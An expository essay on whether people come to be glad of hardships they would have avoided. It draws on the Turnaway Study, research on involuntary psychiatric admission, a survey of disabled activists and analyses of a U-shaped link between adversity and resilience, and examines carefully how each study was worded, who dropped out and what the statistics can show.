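# Whether people are later glad of hardships they would have chosen to avoid

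## What it means to be glad of a past hardship

People often say they are glad of an experience they would once have tried hard to avoid, such as a training course they hated, an illness, a pregnancy they had not wanted, or even a prison sentence. A hardship here is a painful, costly or effortful experience that the person would have declined if given the choice. Psychologists have studied such gladness through growth after trauma, demographers through women's changing reports of unwanted births, and philosophers through puzzles about regret. Being glad of a hardship is a form of retrospective endorsement, meaning a later preference, all things considered, that the hardship happened.

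Marta, an invented example, is seventeen when her parents enrol her in a residential catering college with a notorious first year. Trainees work fourteen-hour days and the head chef shouts. In November she asks to transfer to the ordinary college near home. She is a minor, so her parents have to sign the form, and they won't. She finishes the year. At thirty she runs her own kitchen, and when a friend asks about that year she says, "I'm glad it happened."

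That sentence could express at least five different claims:

1. I coped.
2. Some good came of it.
3. I no longer wish it had gone otherwise.
4. I prefer it to what would have happened instead.
5. My parents were right to make me stay.

Each of these claims commits Marta to roughly more than the one before. Coping is what psychologists call resilience, which means keeping or regaining good functioning after adversity, and she could have coped even if the year brought her nothing good. Saying that some good came of it claims only a little more, since almost any year brings some good. Marta learned to work fast and met her closest friend, but she can say so without weighing those gains against the hardship.

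Suppose that during the year Marta damaged a wrist, which still hurts, and missed the last months of her grandmother's life. She can sincerely say that she coped and that good came of it, and also that if she could go back to that November she would sign the form herself. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace (2016), in *Précis of The View from Here*, calls the second attitude "all-in regret", a preference that things had been otherwise that would commit a person to changing them if she could. Its opposite is "affirmation", the preference that they should not have been otherwise. Nobody can hold both towards the same thing at the same time, so if Marta regrets the year in this way, she doesn't prefer it to the alternative. She also need not think her parents were right. She accepts the first two claims and rejects the rest, and "I'm glad it happened" is a misleading way for her to put it.

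A person can, however, neither regret a hardship nor be glad of it. Another Marta stopped wishing years ago that she had left, but shrugs when pressed on whether she prefers the year to the one she would have had at the local college. Researchers who ask only "do you regret it?" will count her as glad.

To prefer the year, Marta has to compare it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to her without the hardship. The relevant comparison is with the thirty-year-old she would have been if she had gone to the local college. It is easy to compare Marta at thirty with the less capable Marta of seventeen instead, but she would have turned thirty anyway, and the college would have taught her to cook. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes gladness in this demanding sense as "preferring what has actually happened to what would have happened otherwise".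 A person can have it without feeling particularly happy about the past.

Being glad of a hardship is different from approving of the people who imposed it. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, give an example from James Woodward in which an airline refuses a passenger a seat out of discrimination, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The passenger is surely glad not to have flown, but the airline still wronged him. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, retells a supposedly true story about an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard's intuition is that the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted his son's later approval.

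Conversely, someone whom a health officer confines during an epidemic may think the officer was right and still wish the confinement had never happened. So the five claims don't form a strict scale on which accepting the highest means accepting all the others, and a person's yes to one claim can't be counted as a yes to the next.

### What a study would have to record

To find out how often people in Marta's position come to endorse what happened to them, researchers would need a record, made at the time, that each person wanted to avoid the hardship. They would also need a later judgement, worded to show whether the person now prefers to have gone through it, rather than holding some weaker, related attitude. Finally, they would need a comparison group of similar people who escaped the hardship, and nearly all participants would have to stay in the study.

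What people want has to be recorded before the hardship, because their later reports of it can be badly wrong. For *An Assessment of Childbearing Preferences in Northern Malawi*, Machiyama, Baschieri and colleagues (2015) interviewed married women in up to three rounds, about a year apart. For 1,121 births or pregnancies, they could compare what the woman said before and after. In 250 of these cases, she had said beforehand that she wanted no more children. When asked later what she had wanted at the time she became pregnant, she gave the same answer in only 14% of those 250 cases. By the women's earlier answers, 22% of all the births and pregnancies were unwanted, compared with 4% by their later answers.

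Machiyama and her co-authors think part of the gap, which is usually read as after-the-fact rationalisation, probably reflects a real difference between an abstract preference and an emotional reaction once the pregnancy has occurred. Some of the gap may predate the pregnancy, since a fifth of the women who wanted no more children had changed their answer or become unsure by the next round without having conceived. A record of the earlier wish therefore needs to date from close to the event. Later reports can also be less favourable. *Pregnancy intentions by sexual orientation among pregnancies across the life course* found that as the time between pregnancy and interview grew, reports of having actively tried for a pregnancy became less common and reports of an unwanted one became more common. The researchers had expected the reverse. They could not tell misremembering from real differences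 between earlier and later years, which is a good reason to have a record of the earlier wish.

The wording of the later question matters just as much. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analysed the answers of psychiatric inpatients whom hospitals in ten European countries had detained against their will. Three months later, interviewers asked each patient to rate the admission from 0, "entirely wrong", to 10, "entirely right". This question is about whether the people who imposed the admission were justified, so a patient could answer 8 and still wish it had gone otherwise. Growth questionnaires ask people what positive changes they underwent after a trauma. They address a different claim, that some good came of it, but people's answers may not be accurate even about that. *Testing the Validity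 of Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth in Young Adult Cancer Survivors* reports that in the few direct comparisons, the growth people perceived had essentially no relation to the growth researchers measured.

Asking people is enough to find out whether they endorse a past hardship, but deciding how much weight to give their endorsement requires a comparison group. Suppose 70 of every 100 trainees whose parents made them stay are later glad they stayed, and 70 of every 100 whose parents let them go are later glad they left. Together, these figures give no guidance on what to do with the next trainee, although the first alone would seem to vindicate the parents who made their children stay. More generally, Howard holds that anyone who appeals to another person's future attitudes must consider the attitudes that person would have in all the relevant possible futures, including those in which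 the hardship never happened.

The people who escaped are useful in a second way. *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth* cites research on autobiographical memory in which people generally see themselves as improving over time. Someone who has been through something terrible during that time can easily credit the improvement to it. If the trainees who left also think they have grown a great deal since they were seventeen, the college did not produce all of Marta's growth.

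Researchers can hardly assign hardships at random, but a rule sometimes divides people in a nearly random way. The Turnaway Study, a long American project, recruited people seeking abortions at 30 facilities in 21 states between 2008 and 2010. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* describes one group of 452 who obtained an abortion within the last two weeks before the facility's gestational limit, and another of 231 who were turned away because they came too late. Everyone in both groups had sought an abortion, so their earlier wish is on record. Researchers then interviewed them every six months, in eleven waves. A later commentary by the project's researchers, *The Turnaway Study*, calls the design "quasi-randomized" because the women in the two groups were similar before the abortion was obtained or denied. *Access to abortion and subsequent fertility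 preferences and reproductive outcomes in Nepal* makes the same comparison in a cohort followed from 2019 to 2024.

Even with this design, researchers can estimate only how people like Marta would have fared, on average, at the local college. Neither they nor Marta can know how she herself would have fared there.

### The people nobody can ask

The remaining requirement is that few people drop out. Studies fail this requirement most often, and failing it can reverse a result. This problem is called selection, which is distortion that occurs when the people researchers can ask differ from the whole group that went through the hardship.

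Suppose 100 trainees enter Marta's college. Seventy finish in reasonable shape, and 49 of them are later glad of the year. The other 30 are badly harmed, with breakdowns, addictions or ruined health, and none of them is glad, so 49% of all the trainees endorse the year. Ten years later, a researcher tries to contact everyone. The 70 answer, but the 30 have died, have moved without leaving an address, or hang up when they hear the college's name. The researcher counts 49 glad people among 70 and reports that 70% of former trainees endorse the year. If ten of the 30 also responded, the figure would be 49 out of 80, or 61%, still a comfortable majority even though most of the trainees do not endorse the year.

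Nobody in this example has lied or misremembered. A bigger study wouldn't help either, since 100,000 trainees with the same pattern of non-response would again produce a figure of 70%. A parent deciding whether to sign the form faces all the possible outcomes, so the decision should take into account the trainees who died, even though they have no later preference and it is odd to describe them as withholding endorsement.

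Real follow-up studies lose people in this way. *Looking into the crystal ball* traced young men who had left secure residential care in the Netherlands. Of the 144 who met the criteria, two had died and the researchers could not reach seventeen. Only 46 of the remaining 125 took part. Thirteen of those who refused said they did not want to think back on their time in care, and few of those thirteen were probably glad of it.

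Missing responses could change the result for the psychiatric patients. The study included 2,030 detained patients. Interviewers reached 1,353 of them at three months, and 847 of these, or 62.6%, rated their admission on the "right" side of the scale. If all 677 missing patients disapproved, the share for the whole group would be 42%. If they all approved, it would be 75%. The true share is presumably somewhere in that range, which includes both a clear majority in favour and a clear majority against. The range also covers only patients who joined the study. McLaughlin and colleagues report that only about half of the patients at each centre were eligible, and only about 48% of those consented.

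Researchers sometimes check whether the people who remain in a study resemble the original sample. In *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, 60% of the original sample had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, compared with 62% of those still taking part at three months, and the other characteristics matched about as well. This rules out a crude imbalance in who dropped out, but patients who came to hate the hospital may still have been more likely to drop out than others with the same diagnosis and initial symptoms.

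### Where the gladness could come from

If a study met all these requirements and most of the Martas still said they preferred the year, at least six processes could explain their answer. The year may have done them real good that the alternative would not have done. It may have forced them to try something they otherwise never would have, such as running a kitchen, and discover a talent for it. They may have made a mistake in affective forecasting, the prediction of how one will feel after a future event, and found the year less dreadful than they expected. They may have justified the year to themselves, revising their judgement of it to fit the fact that it happened or what they gave up for it. They may remember the friendships and forget the nights in tears. Or they may have become attached to something that followed from the year, such as a husband they can't wish they had never met.

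What others can learn from Marta's gladness depends on which of these explains it. Suppose another seventeen-year-old at the college wants to leave, and her parents ring Marta for advice. Marta says, truthfully, that she is glad she stayed. If the year really did Marta good, her answer is useful to them, provided the girl is enough like her. If Marta had overestimated how bad the year would be, her answer is a reason to discount some of the girl's dread, but not to think the year will benefit her. If Marta's gladness is self-justification, she might well have said the same about any year she had been unable to get out of, and the parents learn very little.

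Forced discovery is a more awkward case, because the benefit is real but the person might have gained it with less hardship. A trial month in a good kitchen might have shown Marta the same talent.

Attachment is different because it need not involve any mistake or self-deception. Marta loves her husband and would not have met him at the local college, so she prefers the year in which she met him. Her preference is reasonable, but it doesn't help the girl, who has no husband to lose and would presumably grow attached to other people somewhere else. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) discusses a closely related objection, that what parents say about the value of parenthood is unreliable because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

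These processes may all feel alike to Marta, and several could be working at once. Telling them apart would require information she can't supply at thirty: what she predicted in November, how she felt in the worst week of February, how well she cooked before and after, and how the trainees who left are doing.

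## What people say after a hardship they had tried to avoid

The Turnaway Study comes closer to meeting these requirements than most research on the subject. At each interview, researchers asked the women clinics had turned away whether they still wished they could have had the abortion.

### Women whom clinics turned away

Most of these women soon stopped wishing for the abortion. A week after the clinic turned them away, 59% said they still wished they could have had it, and 6% said they didn't know. By the first interview after the birth, those figures had fallen to 11% and 1%. The share giving either answer was 7% around the child's first birthday and 4% at five years. The research team published these figures in 2021, and Snyder (2024), who directs the anti-abortion organisation Secular Pro-Life, quotes them.

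The figures describe the 161 women who gave birth. *Perceived stress and emotional social support among women who are denied or receive abortions* reports that, of the rest, 44 obtained an abortion elsewhere and five had a miscarriage or stillbirth. The researchers also left out one facility where 90% of the women turned away had found an abortion elsewhere. Leaving out women who didn't give birth is reasonable, because they can't later be glad that they did. But those who found an abortion elsewhere were probably more determined than average to avoid giving birth, or better able to pay for a journey, so the 161 may have been less opposed to giving birth than the whole group that clinics turned away.

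It is surprising that only 65% of the women still wished they had had the abortion a week after being turned away. Snyder (2021), in *Five years later, 96% of women denied abortion no longer wish they...*, takes this as a sign that many were ambivalent when they arrived at the clinic, which is plausible for some of them. Guttmacher Institute's *One Week Later, Women Denied an Abortion Feel More Regret and Less Relief* reports that 50% of the women felt some regret at one week and 49% felt some relief. The research team also interviewed fifteen of the women at length, and anti-abortion beliefs had contributed to some of these women's early positive feelings. But a week is also long enough to begin coming to terms with a refusal, so the other 35% may include women who had badly wanted the abortion on the day.

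However, ambivalence can't explain the later fall. Even if everyone who still wished for the abortion at five years, or wasn't sure, came from the original 65%, more than nine in ten of that 65% must have changed their answer. This assumes that the women who left the study resembled those who stayed.

Most of the decline, 53 of the 61 percentage points, had happened by the first interview after the birth. At that point the women still knew little about how their lives would turn out, and they were going through some of the hardest months financially. If they had changed their minds because the birth turned out to be good for them overall, one would expect a slower decline, as the benefits became clear.

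In those months the women also met their babies, and an abortion became impossible. One of the women interviewed at length was attached to her child and wondered how she could ever have thought of an abortion, because "now I have a lovely son". Other women may have stopped wishing for something they could no longer have, as people often do.

Comparing the women who placed the baby for adoption with those who raised the child is a rough way to tell these apart, since the abortion had become equally impossible for both groups. At five years, 15% of the women who placed the baby for adoption still wished they could have had the abortion, compared with 2% of those who raised the child, according to figures Snyder takes from a book by the demographer Diana Greene Foster, who led the study. The team's statistical models also linked adoption to more negative feelings about having been refused the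 abortion.

This suggests that living with the child matters, but the evidence is weak, because only 15 of the 161 women chose adoption, and 15% of them is about two women. Adoption can also be a hardship itself. *The Insult of Involuntary Adoption and the Moral Seriousness of MOTHERHOOD* describes a mother who was certain that reuniting with her daughter after thirty-five years would heal her, and found that it did not. A woman in her position might wish for the abortion because of her grief over the adoption. If anything, I would take from the adoption figures that the other 85% no longer wished for the abortion either, although they had no child at home to be attached to.

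Dropout is less of a threat here than in the psychiatric example. *Fact Sheet*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research organisation, reports that 31% of invited women took part in the first interview and 17% in the last. If the 161 women dropped out at the same rate as the whole group, about 88 of them answered at five years. Even if all the missing women still wished for the abortion, slightly more than half of the 161 would not. This calculation leaves out the women who never joined, who were the majority of those invited.

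### What the refusal cost them

The women's lives did not become easier just because they had stopped wishing for the abortion. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that the women whom clinics turned away had more life-threatening complications at the end of pregnancy, such as eclampsia and infections. Those who gave birth went on to report worse health and more chronic pain than the women who had abortions. ANSIRH, the research group at the University of California, San Francisco, that ran the study, reports in *The harms of denying a woman a wanted abortion* (2020) that physical violence from the man involved in the pregnancy decreased for women who had abortions but not for those who gave birth after a refusal. After five years, the women whom clinics had refused were also more likely to be raising children alone.

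The refusal harmed these women economically, but people disagree about how long the harm lasted. Six months after the refusal, they were more likely to be out of work, to receive public assistance and to live below the federal poverty line. The researchers stress that hardship and financial distress went on for years, while Snyder stresses that income and employment had become similar in the two groups by the end of the study, and that measures such as unpaid debts converged after about three years. These descriptions are compatible, because people can be poor for years before they catch up.

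Other outcomes differed little. When the children were 18 months old, 91% of the mothers whom clinics had refused an abortion were bonding normally with them, compared with 97% of women who had an abortion and later had a child. The researchers found no lasting difference in mental health.

A woman who was refused an abortion could be in worse health and have spent years short of money, and still say five years later that she no longer wished she had had it. Her answer may be sincere, but it doesn't measure whether the refusal was good for her.

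### The women who had the abortion

The study also followed women who had the abortion they sought. Rocca, Samari and colleagues (2020), in *Emotions and decision rightness over five years following an abortion*, analysed the answers of 667 of them. Each interview asked whether, given the situation, the decision to have an abortion was right for them. About 95% said yes at each interview. The researchers counted "don't know" as a no.

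Newspapers often gave a slightly different account. The Day, a Connecticut newspaper, reported that the share rose from 95% just after the abortion to 99% at five years. This seems to compare a raw figure with a modelled one. The raw share stayed at about 95% throughout. The 99% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the women and for missing interviews, and the same model puts the share at one week at 97.5%. The rise from 97.5% to 99% is small enough to be chance.

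People can call a decision right and still feel some regret about it. A week after an abortion close to the clinic's time limit, 41% of women felt at least some regret and 90% felt some relief, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Just over half of the 667 women had found the decision somewhat or very difficult. Their feelings then faded. At five years, the average score on a scale from 0 to 4 was 0.4 for regret and 1.0 for relief, which was still the most common feeling. A woman who had no money and a violent partner could also think the abortion was right "given the situation" and wish very much that her situation had been different.

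Critics doubt that these answers represent all women who have abortions. Only 37.5% of eligible women agreed to take part, and the Charlotte Lozier Institute cites research in which women who expected strong negative feelings were more likely to refuse or drop out. Rocca and colleagues reply that they have no reason to think women joined because of how their feelings would change over five years. That is a better argument for the flat trend than for the 95% figure, because if unhappy women declined to join, the figure would be too high at every wave and still look stable.

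Another objection is that five years is too short. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women’s Satisfaction* cites a survey of women who had sought counselling after an abortion, in which 63% reported a period of denying or repressing negative feelings, lasting more than five years on average. But women who seek counselling are much more likely than others to be distressed, so the survey can't show how common such delayed reactions are.

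These 667 women chose the abortion, so their approval is not gladness about an unwanted hardship. They are the comparison group for the women who were denied one because of the time limit. Most women in both groups came to accept the path they were on. The two percentages measure different things, though, because the women who had abortions judged their own decision, while those who were denied reported whether they still wished they could have had one.

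### Why "no longer wishes" does not mean "is glad"

Campaigners now cite the result for the women whom clinics refused an abortion, but they have changed its wording. The Charlotte Lozier Institute says that 96% of the women "indicated they were glad they had kept their pregnancies". Its footnote shows that the institute counted as glad everyone except the 4% who, after five years, still wished they could have had the abortion.

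Some of the women were surely glad. The women's feelings about the refusal became more positive over the pregnancy and after the birth. But the 96% includes everyone who answered no, and they could have done so for different reasons. A woman may be delighted that the clinic refused her, or she may hardly think about it any more. She may also think her life would have gone better with the abortion, but be unable to wish for it now that she knows her son. Marta's shrug, when friends ask whether she prefers the year at the college, would also count as a no.

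It is also hard to answer yes to this question. When a mother has a five-year-old, saying she still wishes she had had the abortion sounds very much like saying she wishes the child did not exist. Some mothers may be unwilling to say this to an interviewer, or to themselves.

Restatements can err in the other direction. The Christian Institute's *Only 5% of women regret being denied an abortion* quotes Foster as saying that about 5% still wish they had not had the baby and "the rest of them adjust". She denies that this shows the women are better off. Snyder objects to similar language from Foster about women reconciling themselves to parenthood, and correctly points out that nothing in the survey question supports it. A woman who answers no may have adjusted to a disappointment or may be overjoyed. The answers establish at most that nearly all the women who were still taking part had stopped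 wishing for the abortion.

### Patients whom hospitals detained

Psychiatrists who detain a patient often expect the patient to see the point of it later. Some have suggested that patients will even be grateful, an idea known as the "thank you" theory. In *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, Gardner and colleagues (1999) tested this theory at two American university hospitals. They interviewed 433 patients within two days of admission and managed to interview 270 of them again some weeks after discharge.

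Of the patients with usable answers at both interviews, 64 had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital. At the second interview, 33 of these (52%) said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 patients who had accepted the need for hospital at admission later said they had not needed it. If patients were just answering inconsistently, roughly equal numbers should have changed their answers in each direction.

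However, not all 64 had been forced into hospital. Of the patients who denied needing hospital at admission, 41% had entered voluntarily. Of the committed patients who had denied needing it, 61% still did so at the second interview. These are the patients who most resemble Marta, the seventeen-year-old whose parents refused to sign.

The patients also did not seem grateful. Their reports of how much others had coerced them, how fairly staff had treated them and how they felt about the admission hardly changed between interviews. Gardner and colleagues conclude from this that patients had not simply become more cheerful, since a better mood should have made all their answers more positive. It also counts against the "thank you" theory, because a patient can decide that she needed treatment and remain just as offended by the way she got it.

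### Right in retrospect, in Europe and in England

The European patients in the previous section were part of a larger project covering 11 countries. Researchers recruited 2,326 involuntary patients and asked them to rate the admission after one month and after three. At one month, 55% rated it on the "right" side of the scale, and at three months 63% did. These shares varied widely between countries, from 39% to 71% at one month and from 46% to 86% at three. Patients' ages, diagnoses and symptoms did not explain the differences.

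Patients' opinions varied widely, which the 63% doesn't show. At three months, 24% chose "entirely right", 13% chose "entirely wrong", and 11% chose the exact middle of the scale. The researchers grouped those in the middle with the patients who thought the admission wrong, which makes the result look a little more negative than it was.

Part of the rise between one month and three could be due to dropout, if discontented patients were more likely to leave the study. But the Polish site lost almost nobody between the two interviews. There, 138 patients answered the question at one month and 137 at three, and the share who found the admission right rose from 49% to 61%. Dropout can't have produced an increase of that size, so some of these patients changed their minds. Only 7% of the Polish patients were still in hospital at three months, so few can have answered favourably because they depended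 on the staff.

A separate study followed involuntary patients from 22 hospitals in England for a year, with a less favourable result. Only 40% of those interviewed at one year thought their admission had been justified. The difference from the European figures does not show that approval fades, because the patients were different and many more of them were missing from the results. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to an interview at the start and 396 gave one a year later, so the 40% describes only a quarter of those eligible. The researchers suspected that the share would have been even lower if they had reached everyone.

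Both studies also missed people at the beginning. In the 11 countries, 771 eligible patients were too unwell for an interview, 728 had left or absconded before researchers could approach them, and 826 refused. Someone who runs away from a hospital in the first week is unlikely to approve of having been admitted. Earlier studies of involuntary patients found that between 33% and 81% approved in retrospect, depending on the wording of the question and the time since admission.

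### Did illness cause the refusal?

Laws on involuntary admission generally assume that an acute illness prevents patients from recognising that they need care. If so, a patient's later approval deserves more weight than Marta's would, because the patient was not thinking clearly at the time and now is. The original refusal would also have been a symptom, not much like an ordinary wish to avoid something unpleasant.

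The evidence that illness caused the refusals is weaker than one might expect. In the study by Gardner and colleagues, the patients who denied needing hospital had less severe symptoms, on average, than those who accepted it, which is the opposite of what we would see if illness were the cause. The patients who later changed their minds had been almost exactly as ill at admission as those who never did. In the European data, too, the severity of symptoms at admission did not predict later approval once the researchers adjusted for other differences. The English study gives the idea some support, since patients who had been functioning worse at admission were more likely to say later that the admission was justified, perhaps because they remembered how bad things had been.

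How hospitals treat people may also affect whether they later approve of being admitted. English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of the admission a year later. Among the American patients who initially denied needing hospital, 13 of the 18 who did not feel coerced changed their minds, compared with 20 of the 45 who felt coerced. These numbers are small, and the patients who felt coerced may have differed in other ways. Living alone was associated with more approval in England but less across the 11 countries, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on any single predictor.

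Some patients who never changed their minds may have been right that their admission was a mistake. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that some admissions may have been clinical errors, which they had no way of identifying.

### Disabled activists and the magic pill

None of these studies asked people whether they would undo what had happened. Hahn and Belt (2004) came closer in *Disability Identity and Attitudes Toward Cure in a Sample of Disabled Activists*. They surveyed disabled members of ADAPT, an American protest group, at two demonstrations in 1995 and 1998, and obtained 156 usable questionnaires. One item asked how strongly people agreed that they would not want their disability to be cured even if they could take a "magic pill". Of the respondents, 47% agreed, 45% disagreed and 8% were in the middle.

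Many people without disabilities would probably expect nearly everyone to take the pill. Hahn and Belt also cite earlier surveys of small groups of disabled people by a researcher named Weinberg, in which a majority did not want a cure. (Elsewhere in the same article they describe Weinberg's respondents as evenly divided, so the earlier result is presumably not far from half.)

People whose disability began before they turned 18 were more likely to refuse the cure. Someone disabled since birth or early childhood has no earlier adult life to go back to. Such a person may never have been able to decline the disability, so it doesn't quite fit the definition of a hardship used here. Hahn and Belt considered whether people disabled before 18 had lost faith in doctors after years of failed treatment, but their answers about doctors did not support this. They did tend to have a more positive sense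 of themselves as disabled people.

A positive disability identity was the strongest predictor of refusing the cure. This is less informative than it sounds, because one of the statements used to measure it was "In general, I'm glad to be a person with a disability", and people who agree with that are naturally less keen on a cure. The two attitudes did not always go together, though. The average score for positive identity was high, at 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet almost half of the sample would not have refused the cure, so apparently a person can be proud of being disabled and still prefer not to be.

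The sample is far from representative of disabled people. ADAPT's members regularly risked arrest for disability rights, and Hahn, who was disabled and active in the movement, had to collect the answers himself because members were wary of police infiltrators. Only three people refused, but the sample was skewed by who goes to such a demonstration. People whose disability had left them isolated or despairing were probably at home. Hahn and Belt also did not record the type or severity of people's disabilities, although a person in constant pain might well see the pill differently from a deaf person.

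The pill also changes only the future. Someone who lost the use of her legs in an accident at thirty might refuse the pill at fifty because her friends, work and politics now depend on being disabled, and still wish the accident had never happened. How well people adapt to disability and how badly others predict this are separate questions.

### Where the answers fall among the five claims

Each of these questions matches a different part of what Marta might have meant by "I'm glad it happened".

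| Who answered | What they said | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Women who gave birth after a clinic refused them, at five years | 96% did not say they still wished for the abortion or were unsure | I no longer wish it had gone otherwise |
| Patients who had denied needing hospital, in Gardner and colleagues | 52% said they had needed it | Some good came of it |
| Involuntary patients in 11 European countries, at three months | 63% found the admission right | They were right to do it |
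| Involuntary patients in England, at one year | 40% found the admission justified | They were right to do it |
| Disabled activists, in Hahn and Belt | 47% would refuse a cure | I prefer it to the alternative, but only from now on |

Some of these answers only loosely match the question of whether people were later glad. Patients who say they needed hospital are saying that treatment was called for, not necessarily that it helped. A patient may also think it was right that she went into hospital but wrong that the police took her there. The table leaves out the women who had abortions because they were judging their own choice.

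The highest figure is for one of the less demanding claims. Only one question came close to measuring whether people preferred the hardship to its alternative. The respondents were committed activists, and fewer than half of them gave the answer that would count as gladness. The equivalent question for the women whom clinics turned away would be whether they prefer their present life to the one they would have had after an abortion. To answer it, a mother would have to imagine that other life in detail, including the absence of her child, and judge it fairly, and it isn't clear that many parents could do that.

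## Moderate adversity and later resilience

People can stop wishing that a hardship had gone otherwise even when it did them no good, so researchers looking for a real benefit can measure how well people function afterwards rather than ask what they think of the hardship. Psychologists have tested the idea that moderate adversity makes people more resilient, while a great deal of it damages them and having none leaves them unprepared. By adversity they mean events such as bereavement, divorce, assault and serious illness, which almost anyone would have chosen to avoid.

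### How coping could make the next hardship easier

The psychologist Richard Dienstbier called the process toughening. Others call it steeling, or stress inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine.

Suppose a busy Friday night at the catering college frightens Marta, but she just manages to get the food out and then has two days to recover. She has learned what to do first when orders pile up, and that she can get through a night like that. The following Friday she expects to cope, so she is calmer and works better, which makes her more confident. In Dienstbier's theory, this toughness can carry over to unrelated troubles, such as an illness or a break-up.

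The process can also fail. If the work is beyond her, Marta mostly learns that she can't cope, and if she never gets a rest, she starts each night in a worse state than the last. She may then react more strongly to later stress, which researchers call sensitisation. A girl whose parents had shielded her from every difficulty would also be badly prepared, because she would have had no practice at coping. The theory therefore predicts that people who have faced some adversity will do better than people who have faced none or a lot.

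### Counting the hardships of 2,398 Americans

Seery, Holman and Silver (2010), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, tested this prediction on 2,398 American adults. A survey company had recruited them by dialling random telephone numbers, and the sample closely resembled the national population. By about September 2002, they had reported which of 37 negative events had ever happened to them, and at what age. The researchers totalled the events for each person, counting each kind up to four times. The median total was seven and the highest was 71. Only 194 people (8.1%) reported none.

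Between March 2003 and September 2004, the same people reported up to three times on their general distress (recent symptoms such as depression and anxiety), how far their health interfered with work and social life, their satisfaction with life, and their symptoms of posttraumatic stress related to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Unlike questionnaires on perceived growth, these questions covered only how people were doing at the time. About 83% of the sample gave follow-up answers, and those who had been doing badly at the start were no more likely to drop out.

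Overall, more adversity went with worse outcomes. For each standard deviation of extra adversity (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average), distress was 0.17 standard deviations higher and life satisfaction 0.06 lower. But a straight line can't reveal a benefit that appears only at the low end, so Seery and colleagues also fitted a curve:

outcome = a + b × adversity + c × adversity²

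Here a is the predicted outcome for someone with no adversity, b is the slope of the curve at zero adversity, and c determines how sharply the curve bends. For distress, b was −0.227 and c was 0.101. The negative b means that distress falls as adversity increases from zero, and the positive c means that the fall slows and distress eventually rises.

The slope of the curve is b + 2c × adversity, and the curve is lowest where the slope is zero. For distress, this happens when adversity equals 0.227 ÷ (2 × 0.101), or about 1.12. At that point, −0.227 × 1.12 + 0.101 × 1.12² is about −0.13, so predicted distress is about 0.13 standard deviations below the level for people with no adversity. The same calculation gives somewhat larger differences for the other outcomes.

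| Outcome | b | c | Turning point | Difference from no adversity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General distress | −0.227 | 0.101 | 1.12 | 0.13 lower |
| Interference with work and social life | −0.358 | 0.124 | 1.44 | 0.26 lower |
| Posttraumatic stress symptoms | −0.352 | 0.111 | 1.59 | 0.28 lower |
| Life satisfaction | 0.340 | −0.100 | 1.70 | 0.29 higher |

Seery and colleagues expressed the turning points in standard deviations, not numbers of events, after compressing the adversity counts so that a few very high totals would not dominate the result. In the plain averages, people with two to four events tended to do best, and the researchers suggest that the turning point may be around three. They doubt that anyone could identify a precise ideal number.

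These benefits are small, and for distress, the harm at high levels of adversity is larger. The published slopes imply that people with more adversity than about 87% of the sample had predicted distress roughly 0.38 standard deviations above that of people with none. Since 69% of the sample had experienced five or more adverse events, most American adults are, on this curve, already past the point where more adversity goes with better functioning.

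### Reactions to a new hardship

A person could be doing well because life has been fairly easy, without being especially resilient. According to the theory, moderate adversity makes people react less to the next hardship. To test this, Seery and colleagues asked which of the events had happened in the six months before the March 2003 survey, and examined outcomes over the next year and a half, allowing for how people had been doing before the new events.

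Each standard deviation increase in recent adverse events was associated with 0.27 standard deviations more distress among people with no earlier adversity, and 0.12 among people with high earlier adversity. The fitted curve falls to about 0.03 between these levels, so people with moderate earlier adversity seemed to hardly react to recent events. Life satisfaction and interference with daily life followed the same pattern. The results for posttraumatic stress were similar, but at the low end of earlier adversity they were weak enough to be due to chance.

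This is the study's most impressive result, because the theory predicted it and a general tendency to complain would not easily produce it. The result still depends on the shape of a fitted curve.

### Why a curve can turn when the data do not

An equation with a squared term describes a parabola, which always has a turning point. Suppose people with none, one, two, three and four adverse events have average distress scores of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. In this example, adversity never helps; it is harmless up to two events and harmful after that. The parabola that best fits these five scores is roughly 0.03 − 0.36 × adversity + 0.21 × adversity², and its lowest point is at about 0.8 events. A researcher who looked only at the fitted curve would conclude that one hardship is better than none.

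Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, argues that researchers often make this mistake. They usually test for a U-shape by checking whether the squared term is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily produce. But a significant squared term shows only that the relationship bends. In some of his simulations, this test indicated a U-shape every time in data from a logarithmic curve, which flattens out but never reverses direction.

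Simonsohn's alternative is to fit two separate straight lines, one through the low values and one through the high values. The test finds a U-shape only if the lines slope in opposite directions and each slope is significant on its own. To choose where to divide the data, his procedure moves the dividing point to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, which is why he calls it "Robin Hood". When he applied the test to two published psychology papers, the supposed reversal was far from significant. Two U-shapes from another researcher's paper passed the test.

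Besides checking the squared term, Seery and colleagues tested whether the slope at zero adversity was significantly favourable, and it was for all four outcomes. Simonsohn also objects to such tests, because they take the slope from the fitted parabola and are valid only if the true relationship is a parabola. Seery and colleagues' own checks give some reason for caution, because the favourable slope for distress was not significant when they repeated the analysis without compressing the scores. It remained significant for the other three outcomes.

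The plain averages are better evidence because they don't depend on fitting a curve, and people with two to four events also did better on them. However, a two-line test of these data would need a clear slope among the people with the fewest events, and there were few of them. 194 people reported no events, 94 reported one, and 459 reported two to four.

### Who gets to middle age without a hardship?

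The 194 people who reported no adversity were 44 years old on average. By their own account, none had experienced a parent's death, a parent's divorce, a serious illness in the family or serious money trouble, among other things. People who reach that age without such events may be unusual in ways that also affect their mental health.

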